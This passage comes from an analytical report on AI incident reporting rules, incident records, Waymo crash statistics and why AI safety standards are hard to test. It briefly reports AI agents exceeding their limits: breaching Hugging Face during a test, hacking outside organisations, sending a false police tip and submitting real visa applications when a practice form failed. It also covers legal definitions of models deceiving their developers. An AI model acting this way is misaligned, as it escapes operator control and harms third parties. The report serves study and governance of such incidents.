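The trend can therefore be right even if both totals are far too low. But the self-harm search shows how easily the share can change from one year to the next. If the estimates are too uncertain, the method sensibly leaves the question unclassified. Mengesha and colleagues are less cautious when exposure grows and harm per use falls, which they take as a sign that existing safeguards are working. Harm per use could also fall because inexperienced users had learned what not to ask, or because new users used AI for safer tasks.

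### What the law requires

Compulsory reports could be more complete than news stories if the rules covered enough events. In the EU, Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to report serious incidents. This duty was originally due to start in August 2026, but the European Commission later proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems. Even on the original timetable, it could have produced at most four months of reports by December 2026.

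According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, Article 55 separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", and the Commission has said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. A voluntary code of practice adds specific deadlines, which TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes. China also had a reporting mandate for general-purpose AI by July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

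In the United States, the main reporting rules are state laws. California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, to report "critical safety incidents". According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), New York's RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois use essentially the same definition and take effect at the beginning of 2027. An earlier version of New York's law set a different threshold of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

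The federal process is newer and less settled. In October 2026 a White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told AI companies that they must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Its statement specified no penalties, according to Aydogan's *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (2026). Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that afterwards the task force put a senior Pentagon official in charge of designing the process and three federal agencies published voluntary practices for developers.

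These practices define a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without being told to, takes significant actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. Companies can report these incidents as well as near misses, meaning events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Near misses | Publication |
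|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | Excluded | Not required |
| EU, Article 55 | The same | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 5 days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm | Excluded | Not required |
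| California, SB 53 | Injury or death from stolen or altered models or from loss of control, catastrophic harm, or certain deception by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Excluded, apart from the deception | Not required |
| New York, RAISE Act | Essentially the same as California | 72 hours | As in California | Not required |
| US federal process | Incidents involving a developer's models | Immediately | Voluntary | Process still in design |

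Reporting deadlines have little effect on how complete the record is, since a company can't report an incident it hasn't discovered. The rules on which incidents must be reported matter far more. Fischer and Presta wrote at the end of November 2026 that no case of an agent breaking out of its limits had clearly met the threshold in the state laws, so California's file on such cases could be empty even though several are public knowledge.

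Researchers may not have access to AI incident reports. Mengesha and colleagues point out that EU reports go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, lists sharing incident information as a subject for future work.

### Testing the rules on the Hugging Face breach

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed a serious breach of its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models had caused the breach during an internal test. Because the incident is public, we can check which of the rules would have put it on record.

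California's law probably did not require a report. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, went through the four kinds of critical safety incident. Three of them require actual harm, starting with bodily injury, and the breach injured nobody. The fourth requires all of the following:

- The model used deception against its own developer to get around the developer's controls.
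- This happened outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour.
- It demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

The breach might have met the first two conditions. Arnold and Llerena thought the third would be the hardest to satisfy and concluded that OpenAI "arguably" had no duty to report, though they considered the question unsettled. A developer may need a long investigation to find out whether a model was being deceptive, and one purpose of reporting is to prompt such investigations. According to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), OpenAI later asked California to strengthen the law.

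OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office. The office found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was also investigating Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations.

It is unclear whether EU law required OpenAI to report the breach. Fischer and Presta doubt that it met the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. The Commission has said the term includes cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider the breach reportable but warn that future incidents may not be. TNW also questions whether the duties in Article 55 applied, because they begin when a developer puts a model on the market, and OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible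 was a research model it had never released.

When the law is this unclear, the number of reports partly depends on how each company interprets it. OpenAI filed an EU report about agents that had hijacked a German wiki, although TNW noted that nobody had demonstrated any measurable harm. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI had filed no formal report about another security incident, known as RubyGems, when Euractiv asked the Commission about it. A researcher counting EU reports would have included the first incident and missed the second.

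Publicity also affects how many incidents are recorded. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after the Hugging Face breach, other AI developers quickly identified similar incidents that they had not previously discovered or disclosed. A graph of known incidents would have risen steeply that summer, partly because companies had started looking. Matias and Zhang also want independent reporting to cover openly available models and the agents people build with them. Laws that apply only to a few large developers will miss most of these.

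### What companies disclose voluntarily

By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents…* (2026). Without the number of agent runs, we can't tell from these cases whether the agents failed once in a million runs or once in a billion.

The dates also do not show that the agents were worse in May and June than in later months. OpenAI may have tested different models then, searched those months' logs more thoroughly, or not yet found the later cases.

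Anthropic's disclosures that October show how long discovery can take. One of its models had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, but Hoefer reports that Anthropic didn't detect this until late September and the police didn't learn of it until early October. A count of July's incidents made in August would have missed it, just as early counts of medical device incidents miss late reports. Automated monitoring doesn't always solve this problem. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

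Another of Anthropic's models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted it. It did this once in May and 19 times in August, and the State Department processed none of the applications. A researcher could count this as one fault, two episodes or 20 unauthorised applications, so two companies with the same failures could publish very different totals. Sidhu and colleagues list how to treat repeated failures as an open problem.

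Companies also differ in how readily they disclose incidents. When Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and only did so after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment, according to Fischer and Presta. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a health statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. A company that searches its logs carefully and publishes everything it finds will look more dangerous than one that does neither.

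Even so, these accounts are valuable evidence of how agents fail. One case is enough to disprove a claim that an agent will never leave its practice environment. People can also use cases to find mistakes that existing tests leave out, and write standards that address them. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. The registry contains 92 failures that involved no attacker, 87 of which caused real harm, so an agent could pass every InjecAgent test and still delete a customer's database on its own.

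### Scoring the records against the four requirements

The main fields in the public AI incident databases describe the harm, the system and the cause, but not *conformance*, meaning whether the developer was following a standard. The Agent Incident Registry has fields for safeguards, but for 390 of its 487 entries the sources had no information on how the safeguards performed. Lists of certificate holders would not establish conformance either, because a company's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may not cover the system that failed.

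AI incident records also don't give *complete counts*. The databases miss incidents that get no publicity, the legal reports cover only incidents that meet high thresholds, and the voluntary disclosures depend on how hard each company looks. Following a standard may also change how much a company records. Developers that follow the federal practices keep detailed logs, which should help them find more of their own failures.

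A *comparison group* is hard to find in the records, because different kinds of system enter them in different ways. Among the 336 registry entries in which an agent built on generative AI took the action in question, 8% of those about assistants involved real harm, compared with 54% of those about fully autonomous agents. This gap is weak evidence that autonomy is dangerous, because 76 of the 83 entries about assistants came from researchers' demonstrations and warnings, which rarely involve harm, compared with 26 of the 59 about fully autonomous agents. Among attacks and spontaneous failures, harm was similarly common in both groups, occurring in six of the seven cases involving assistants and 30 of the 33 involving fully autonomous agents. Comparing systems that follow a standard with systems that don't could mislead in the same way, for example if researchers preferred to test products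 from well-known, certified companies.

*Exposure*, the amount a system is used, is missing from almost all incident records. The usage index covers the whole industry, so it can't be used to calculate separate accident rates for companies that follow a standard and companies that don't. Developers could count their agents' runs, but public accounts of failures seldom include those counts. Automated vehicles are the main exception, since some operators publish both crashes and mileage.

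## Automated driving: an AI application with accident counts and mileage

Automated cars are the clearest example of AI with accident data. In the United States, companies have to report their automated cars' crashes to the federal government. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, also publishes its mileage, so researchers can calculate its crash rates and compare them with human drivers'. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver.

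### The Standing General Order

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required crash reports since 2021 under a Standing General Order. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) applies to named manufacturers and operators. It covers automated driving systems, which can do all the driving in at least some conditions, and Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while a human driver pays attention. A company must report a crash on a public road if its system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact and the crash was serious enough.

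Companies have five days to report a crash involving an automated driving system if someone is killed or taken to hospital, a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist is hit, an airbag goes off or a vehicle needs a tow. Less serious crashes go into monthly reports. These previously had to include any contact that caused, or allegedly caused, any damage. Under an amendment in force since 16 June 2025, the damage generally has to exceed $1,000, unless the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved.

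In May 2025, a robotaxi operator had to report a crash if another driver bumped into its stationary vehicle and left a $300 scratch. By July 2025, the operator no longer had to report that crash, but it still has to report one with the same damage if the robotaxi hits the other car.

This makes counts from before and after June 2025 hard to compare. In 41% of the collisions with vehicles and objects that Waymo has reported, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. If half of such collisions stopped being reportable, the total would fall by about a fifth even if driving did not improve. The remaining crashes would also make the robotaxis look worse, because the new threshold removes only crashes in which something else hit them. If robotaxis hit something else in 10 of 100 crashes, and 40 of the other 90 became too minor to report, the share in which they hit something else would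 rise from 10% to 17%.

Researchers can avoid most of this problem by counting only crashes that were reportable throughout, such as those that set off an airbag. Tow-aways were also reportable throughout, but they are a poor measure of severity because operators tow any automated car that can't keep driving itself, even if the damage is slight. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found 791 crashes in which only the automated car needed a tow and 159 in which the other vehicle did.

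According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, companies do not have to report their mileage or the size of their fleets.

### Waymo's cars and human drivers

The best independent comparison is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers. It compares Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024.

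Human drivers would not report most crashes this minor to the police, so dividing Waymo's crash reports by its miles would not give a comparable rate. They therefore read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. Of 736 crashes across all companies, 159 qualified, including doubtful cases. Waymo's cars had 64 of these while driving with nobody at the wheel, in 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, or 68% fewer (95% interval 60% to 75%). Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower than that of human drivers (68% to 89%).

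The result varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, though Waymo had only two crashes there. The mix of cities doesn't explain the overall gap, since weighting the human rates by where Waymo drove changes the overall reduction only from 68% to 67%. Some types of crash were too rare to compare. Waymo's rate of crashes involving cyclists was 19% higher, but it had only three such crashes, and the interval runs from 62% lower to 3.7 times as high.

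Waymo's own comparison covers more than five times as many miles. It follows the method of a peer-reviewed study of the first 56.7 million miles, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). The table shows injury crashes up to June 2026.

| Type of injury crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
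| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| All types, including others | about 1,020 | about 180 | −82% |

The interval for the 82% figure is about 79% to 85%, allowing only for chance. Crashes that caused serious injury or death were 95% less common, with about three where human drivers would have had 58. The interval for the 95% figure is wider, about 85% to 99%.

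Rear-end collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. In most of the serious ones, the other driver probably ran into the robotaxi. Jang studied driverless cars from all companies, most of them Waymo's, and found that they were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle in front.

### How the human benchmark changes the result

The expected numbers in the table are not raw police figures. Waymo starts with police-reported crashes and official mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, and leaves out freeways. It then gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because crashes are more common per mile in dense parts of a city. Finally, it allows for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates nobody reports to the police:

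adjusted human rate = police-reported rate ÷ (1 − 0.32).

This raises the human rate by 47%. Without it, Waymo's injury crash rate would be about 74% lower than the human rate instead of 82%.

The choice of area can matter more. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues uses 1.27. The allowance for unreported crashes explains only a small part of this difference. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, because the IIHS figure covers the wider urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's concentrates on the streets its cars use. Waymo's comparison gives its cars 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and the IIHS figures give 76% fewer.

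Waymo's cars are also newer than the average car, and newer cars have better safety equipment, but this seems to explain little of the gap. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury insurance claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

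Empty cars are a bigger problem for the injury figures. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes had nobody inside, so fewer people could get hurt. A crash is more likely to injure someone when the car is human-driven than when it is driverless, and Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of that difference. But airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and Waymo's rate of crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle was also 82% lower.

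Neither comparison could adjust for time of day, and both include drunk and distracted drivers in the human average. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that fewer crashes than that average does not make a car "safe". Still, there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash much less often than people do on ordinary city streets. That evidence doesn't cover other companies, which publish little or no mileage.

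### School buses, closed lanes and ambulances

Crash rates leave out dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash. In December 2025 Waymo issued a recall, in the form of a software update, because some of its cars had stopped for a school bus and then set off again before the bus had turned off its flashing lights or pulled in its stop arm (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025).

In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. Most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing it, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. So the update did not eliminate the problem, but it may still have reduced it. Waymo drove roughly 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, compared with about 170 million in all the years before. People may also have been watching for such incidents more closely. To judge the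 update, NHTSA would need to know how often Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus before and after it.

California barred Waymo from its freeways that same month. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, three of the company's cars had driven into closed construction zones, and another had tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic. Waymo then issued two more recalls, which covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Waymo said the closed-lane problem had caused no collisions. Any such collisions would not have affected the comparisons with human drivers, which exclude freeways.

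Crash data would not include harm that happens without a crash, for example if a patient died because a robotaxi blocked an ambulance. In July 2026 the head of NHTSA described a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026).

### How many miles it takes to judge deaths

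Fatal crashes are still too rare to show whether Waymo's cars have fewer of them than human drivers do. The police records that Teoh and colleagues used include 4,895 human drivers involved in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in 1.1 fatal crashes, on average, in their 50 million miles up to 2024. They were in none, but a fleet with the same fatal crash rate as human drivers would have had about a one-in-three chance of that result.

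The rule of three, which earlier gave the failure-free hours an airliner's software would need, also gives the distance a fleet must drive without a fatal crash to show that its rate is below the human one:

3 ÷ (2.2 per 100 million miles) ≈ 136 million miles.

The national fatality rate gives a longer distance. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the rate at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles, which would require 210 to 270 million miles. But that rate includes freeways, and it usually counts deaths rather than vehicles involved, so a two-car collision that kills one person counts once even though both drivers were in a fatal crash. The IIHS figure is therefore a better match for a single fleet's record.

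Waymo has passed all of these distances, but the rule applies only to a fleet with no fatal crashes, and Waymo does not publish deaths separately. It says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles, so Waymo could show a lower rate only if its cars had been in at most one. The total of about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths means few can have been fatal, though Waymo leaves out cases for which it could not get a police report.

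Smaller improvements take much longer to detect. If a fleet's fatal crash rate were half the human rate, researchers would need 1.1 billion miles of driving to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Human drivers would have about 24 fatal crashes over that distance. Waymo would reach it in about four more years at its early 2026 pace.

### Testing a car and testing a standard

None of these studies tests a safety standard. Three standards are particularly relevant to automated cars, and they deal with different problems. ISO 26262, described earlier, covers electronic malfunctions. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when every part works as designed but the design isn't good enough. For example, a working camera might send a clear picture to software that mistakes a white lorry for the sky.

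UL 4600, which the US standards body UL first published in 2020, covers the whole automated vehicle. It requires the developer to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe. An independent assessor has to review the argument, and the developer has to keep checking it against what happens on the road. The standard doesn't set a maximum crash rate or prescribe particular road tests.

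Nothing seems to have broken in the school bus incidents, so they look like the kind of problem ISO 21448 covers. They would count against that standard only if Waymo had followed it. Waymo writes a safety case, but a company can do that without meeting all of UL 4600's requirements.

The studies of Waymo measure

R(Waymo's cars) − R(human drivers).

A test of UL 4600 would need an estimate of R(without), the crash rate of the same automated cars without the standard. Human drivers' crash rates can't provide that estimate, because Waymo's cars differ from human-driven cars in more than whatever standards Waymo follows. They also have laser sensors, detailed maps, remote staff and software that alcohol can't impair. If Waymo had built the same cars without following any of the three standards, the studies would have found the same results.

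*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) comes closest to comparing automated cars with one another. It found that driverless cars from Cruise, a General Motors company, crashed more often per mile in San Francisco than Waymo's, based on about one million miles by Waymo and three-quarters of a million by Cruise. Cruise stopped driverless operation in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Even if we knew that only Waymo had conformed to UL 4600, we couldn't attribute the difference to the standard, because the two companies also had different software, sensors and managers.

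A shortage of crashes is no longer the main obstacle. The ideal comparison described for airliners needed about 70 accidents to detect the effect of a standard that halved the accident rate. If non-conforming cars had injury crashes as often as Waymo's do now, and conforming cars had them half as often, a fleet of each kind would need to drive about 70 million miles for the two to have 70 injury crashes in total. Waymo alone has already driven nearly four times as far as each fleet would need to.

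The crash data come from too few companies to show whether a safety standard works. Jang counted 576 crashes of vehicles with no driver on board from 2021 to 2024, and 79% of them involved Waymo. Another billion miles by Waymo would make its crash rate more precise, but would not separate the effect of a standard from the effects of everything else the company does. Researchers would need to compare several companies that conform to the standard with several that don't.

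Those companies would probably also drive in different places. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 3.4 times as many injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Two equally good robotaxi fleets, one in each city, could therefore have very different crash rates. Researchers could compare each fleet with local human drivers, but the two benchmarks for San Francisco show how much the result would depend on which local drivers they chose.

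They would also have to find out which companies conform to the standards. NHTSA's crash files identify the company and the vehicle but not the safety standards the company followed, and developers choose what to disclose about the standards they follow voluntarily. Even conformance with compulsory standards can be uncertain, because US manufacturers certify their own vehicles. In September 2026 Tesla began running the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, and told NHTSA that it met all applicable federal standards. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency opened an inquiry the same day into the data behind that statement, including how far it depended on Tesla deciding that some standards did not apply.

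Software updates add another difficulty, because a company might replace a version of a car's software a few weeks after an assessor approves it. Waymo combines the miles from all its releases because separating them would leave too few crashes in each group. Outsiders may not be able to sort the crashes by version, because NHTSA lets companies ask to keep the version of the driving system confidential.

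Teoh and colleagues want the government to require every operator to report its mileage by month and location. Researchers could then calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors, but they would still not know which of those companies followed UL 4600.

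## The argument that AI safety standards cannot be tested yet

Most AI systems have much worse records than automated cars do. That suggests a simple argument:

1. To test a safety standard by its results, researchers need a record of who conforms, a complete count of accidents, exposure figures and a comparison group.
2. Researchers who study AI safety standards don't have these things.
3. Therefore nobody can yet test AI safety standards by their results.

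The first premise follows from the definition of a standard's effect, but it is slightly too strong, because even crude records might reveal the effect of a standard that prevented 99% of accidents. However, the better workplace studies mostly put the effect of certification between 10% and 30%, and errors in AI incident records could easily hide a change of that size or make one appear where there was none. The second premise describes the records available in late 2026, so the conclusion may not remain true.

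Researchers can test parts of an AI safety standard without waiting for accidents, and developers could keep most of the missing records, such as the number of times an agent runs. The current lack of records therefore doesn't show that AI standards can never be tested, though some people might conclude that it does. McDermid drew a similar conclusion about software standards in general.

It would also be a mistake to conclude that AI standards don't work. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that a standard works, and commissions a study with only 10% power and a 5% risk of a false alarm. The study will probably find nothing, because that happens 90% of the time if the standard works and 95% of the time if it doesn't. After such a result, the chance that the standard works is

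0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.95) ≈ 49%.

The regulator has learned almost nothing. With no study at all, the estimate should stay at 50%.

The argument also doesn't show that governments shouldn't require AI standards. Whether they should depends on what the standards cost, how likely they are to help and what could happen in the meantime.

### Who has adopted which standard

A record of adoption should be the easiest of the four requirements to meet, because it can be compiled without waiting for accidents. The table covers the main AI standards, including developers' own policies.

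| Standard | Adopters | Available since | How outsiders can check conformance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Many kinds of organisation, total unknown | December 2023 | Certificate from an auditor |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Unknown | 2023 | No certificate or register |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | 22 developers | July 2025 | Public list of signatories, but not of who conforms |
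| European harmonised standards | Too early to say | October 2026 (first one) | Too early to say |
| Frontier safety frameworks | At least 12 developers, each with its own | More than half since 2025 | No standardised audit |

ISO/IEC 42001 has the best evidence of conformance, because an outside body audits each organisation before issuing a certificate. According to the AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)*, Anthropic received one in January 2025, and later recipients included the software company UiPath and Changi Airport in Singapore. KPMG Canada (2026), part of an accounting and consulting group, announced its own certification and said the experience would help it advise clients. An airport, a consultancy and a frontier AI developer are very unlikely to have the same kinds of AI accident, so a comparison of certified and uncertified organisations would first have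 to group them by type.

It is also hard to find out how many organisations hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. ISO (2025) counted certificates for 16 standards in its survey for 2024, including 542,527 for the workplace safety standard ISO 45001, but did not include ISO/IEC 42001. The certificates may also not be equivalent, because ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the bodies that issue them, was published only in 2025, after Anthropic had received its certificate.

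The NIST framework is the US standards agency's voluntary guide to managing AI risks, grouped under the headings govern, map, measure and manage. Companies can use as much of it as they like and don't have to tell anyone how much they use. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, point out that it lacks the detailed procedures organisations would need to apply it consistently. Two companies that say they follow the framework may therefore have done quite different things.

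The EU code of practice sets out how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the AI Act. Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign, three weeks after the code came out. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 22, including xAI, which signed only the safety and security chapter. A researcher would have to find out why the numbers differ, because a company that left after a year should count as an adopter only for that year.

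Developers who sign the code promise to conform to it, and the Commission has only recently been able to enforce that promise. The AI Act's rules for these models became enforceable on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter warning EU leaders that the most demanding obligations still depend on what developers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to be able to check these claims, such as how much computing power a developer used.

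Companies that have not signed the code have to meet the same legal obligations in some other way, so comparing them with signatories would show only whether the code works better than the alternatives they chose.

Harmonised standards have more legal force. Under the AI Act, a high-risk AI system that conforms to one is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these standards in May 2023, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The first, on quality management for AI system providers, came out in October 2026. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) identifies it as EN 18286.

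The standards bodies are still developing the rest of the standards, and by October the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models. The legal rules for high-risk systems now take effect in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Researchers will probably have to wait until at least then for many organizations to adopt the standards, and longer for those organizations to build up accident records.

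A frontier safety framework is a developer's own policy for testing, monitoring and controlling its most capable models. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced one, and described many of the measures as voluntary. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The scores measure what the companies promised, which may differ from what they did and from how safe their models are.

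It is often hard to tell whether a company has kept its promises. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but it is unclear what would count as a violation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that outsiders have rarely assessed compliance, partly because there are no standardised external audits.

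Even perfect audits would not solve the more basic problem that each framework has only one adopter, because each company writes its own. If Anthropic had fewer incidents per million uses than Cohere, its framework might be the reason, but so might any other difference between the companies. To get around this, researchers could group frameworks by a shared feature, such as a commitment to outside testing, but they would still have only a dozen companies to compare.

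### Few developers, short-lived models and changing rules

A dozen companies is a very small sample. Suppose 11 of 12 frontier developers conform to a standard, and the one that doesn't has the highest accident rate. If the standard made no difference, that developer would still have a 1 in 12 chance, or about 8%, of having the highest rate. The result would therefore not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, even with perfect records of billions of uses.

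If two companies had not adopted the standard, the chance that they would have the two worst records by luck is 1 in 66. That result would be statistically significant at the 5% level, but it would appear only if the standard affected the companies' records more than nearly every other difference between them.

Comparing models instead of companies doesn't help much, because developers replace models quickly. Suppose a model causes one serious accident a year on average and its developer replaces it after four months. The model would have a 72% chance of causing no serious accidents before it was replaced. If a standard halved the accident rate, that chance would rise to 85%. Researchers would have to combine many models to detect the difference, as Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases. They would also have to assume that a standard affects each new model in much the same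 way as the last.

A system's conformance to a standard can change even faster than its model does. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that parts of an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep adjusting their models and the software around them. An annual certificate would therefore be weak evidence of whether a system conformed on the day it failed.

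The standards are changing too. Airliner software developers have worked to the same edition of DO-178 since 2011, but the European Commission was still explaining the EU code of practice 15 months after publishing it. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines how to interpret the code's commitment on who within a company is responsible for managing serious risks, and offers a detailed checklist. Developers who followed the code before October 2026 may have interpreted that commitment differently.

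Companies also revise their own frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had become weaker without a clear justification. Because companies don't always publish a list of changes with their reasons, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a retreat. A researcher who treated all versions of a framework as one standard could be averaging a strict version with a lax one.

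Comparisons are even harder because many of these frameworks require stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. If a more capable model then had more serious incidents, its safeguards might appear to have caused them. Medical device researchers face the same problem when they compare pacemakers, which go through stricter checks, with thermometers.

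Some of these problems will become easier with time, since more companies may adopt standards and more incidents will be recorded, but organisations want answers sooner. Consultants and auditors interviewed by Mengesha and colleagues were keen to link incident trends to ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework. The researchers cautioned that, with the available data, an evaluation might take longer than these advisers could wait.

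### A study of 480 incidents

In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) make the closest attempt to connect AI incidents with standards. They started with 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database and kept those from 2020 to 2026 relevant to how organisations manage AI systems already in use. They then removed cases such as deliberate misuse, scams and copyright disputes, which left 480 incidents.

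They compared each incident with parts of the EU AI Act, the NIST framework and the EU's data protection law. A program searched the incident reports for relevant words, such as "recall" or "shutdown" for withdrawing a system, and used the results to judge whether the organisation had done what each provision describes.

Under Article 72 of the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems have to monitor them after release. Mumtaz and colleagues classified 77.1% of the incidents as non-compliant with this article. The result depended heavily on who had discovered the problem:

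| | Incidents | Fully or partly compliant with Article 72 |
|---|---|---|
| Detected by internal monitoring | 24 | 21 (87.5%) |
| Detected by outsiders, such as users or journalists | 456 | 24 (5.3%) |

Compliance was about 17 times as common when the organisation had detected the incident itself. Chance alone is very unlikely to explain this difference (p < 0.001).

But part of the gap comes from how the study measured compliance. The program judged whether an organisation had monitored its system partly by keywords in the reports and partly by how the incident came to light, so an incident detected by internal monitoring tended to count as evidence of monitoring. The gap was much smaller on the study's measure of alignment with the NIST framework, which covers more kinds of activity, with 95.8% for internally detected incidents and 58.1% for the others.

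The term "non-compliant" can also mislead, because Article 72 did not bind anyone at the time of these incidents. The high-risk rules had not yet taken effect, and some of the incidents happened before the AI Act existed. News stories also leave out a lot. Mumtaz and colleagues found evidence of a data protection impact assessment, a formal study of the risks to people's privacy, in only 0.4% of incidents. Journalists rarely have a reason to mention such a document, so many more organisations may have written one.

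Selection effects are another reason not to conclude that monitoring makes organisations 17 times as likely to comply. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that organisations with internal monitoring may already have managed their systems better in other ways. They also expect the database to miss many incidents that organisations detected and fixed before the public heard of them. The 24 internally detected cases are unusual because they became public even though the organisation found the problem itself.

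Even if the 17-fold gap were reliable, it wouldn't show that monitoring prevents accidents, because every system in the sample had an incident. The study compares how the organisations managed them, not how often their systems failed. Suppose a database contains 10 incidents from monitored systems and 100 from unmonitored ones. Any of the situations in this table could have produced those numbers.

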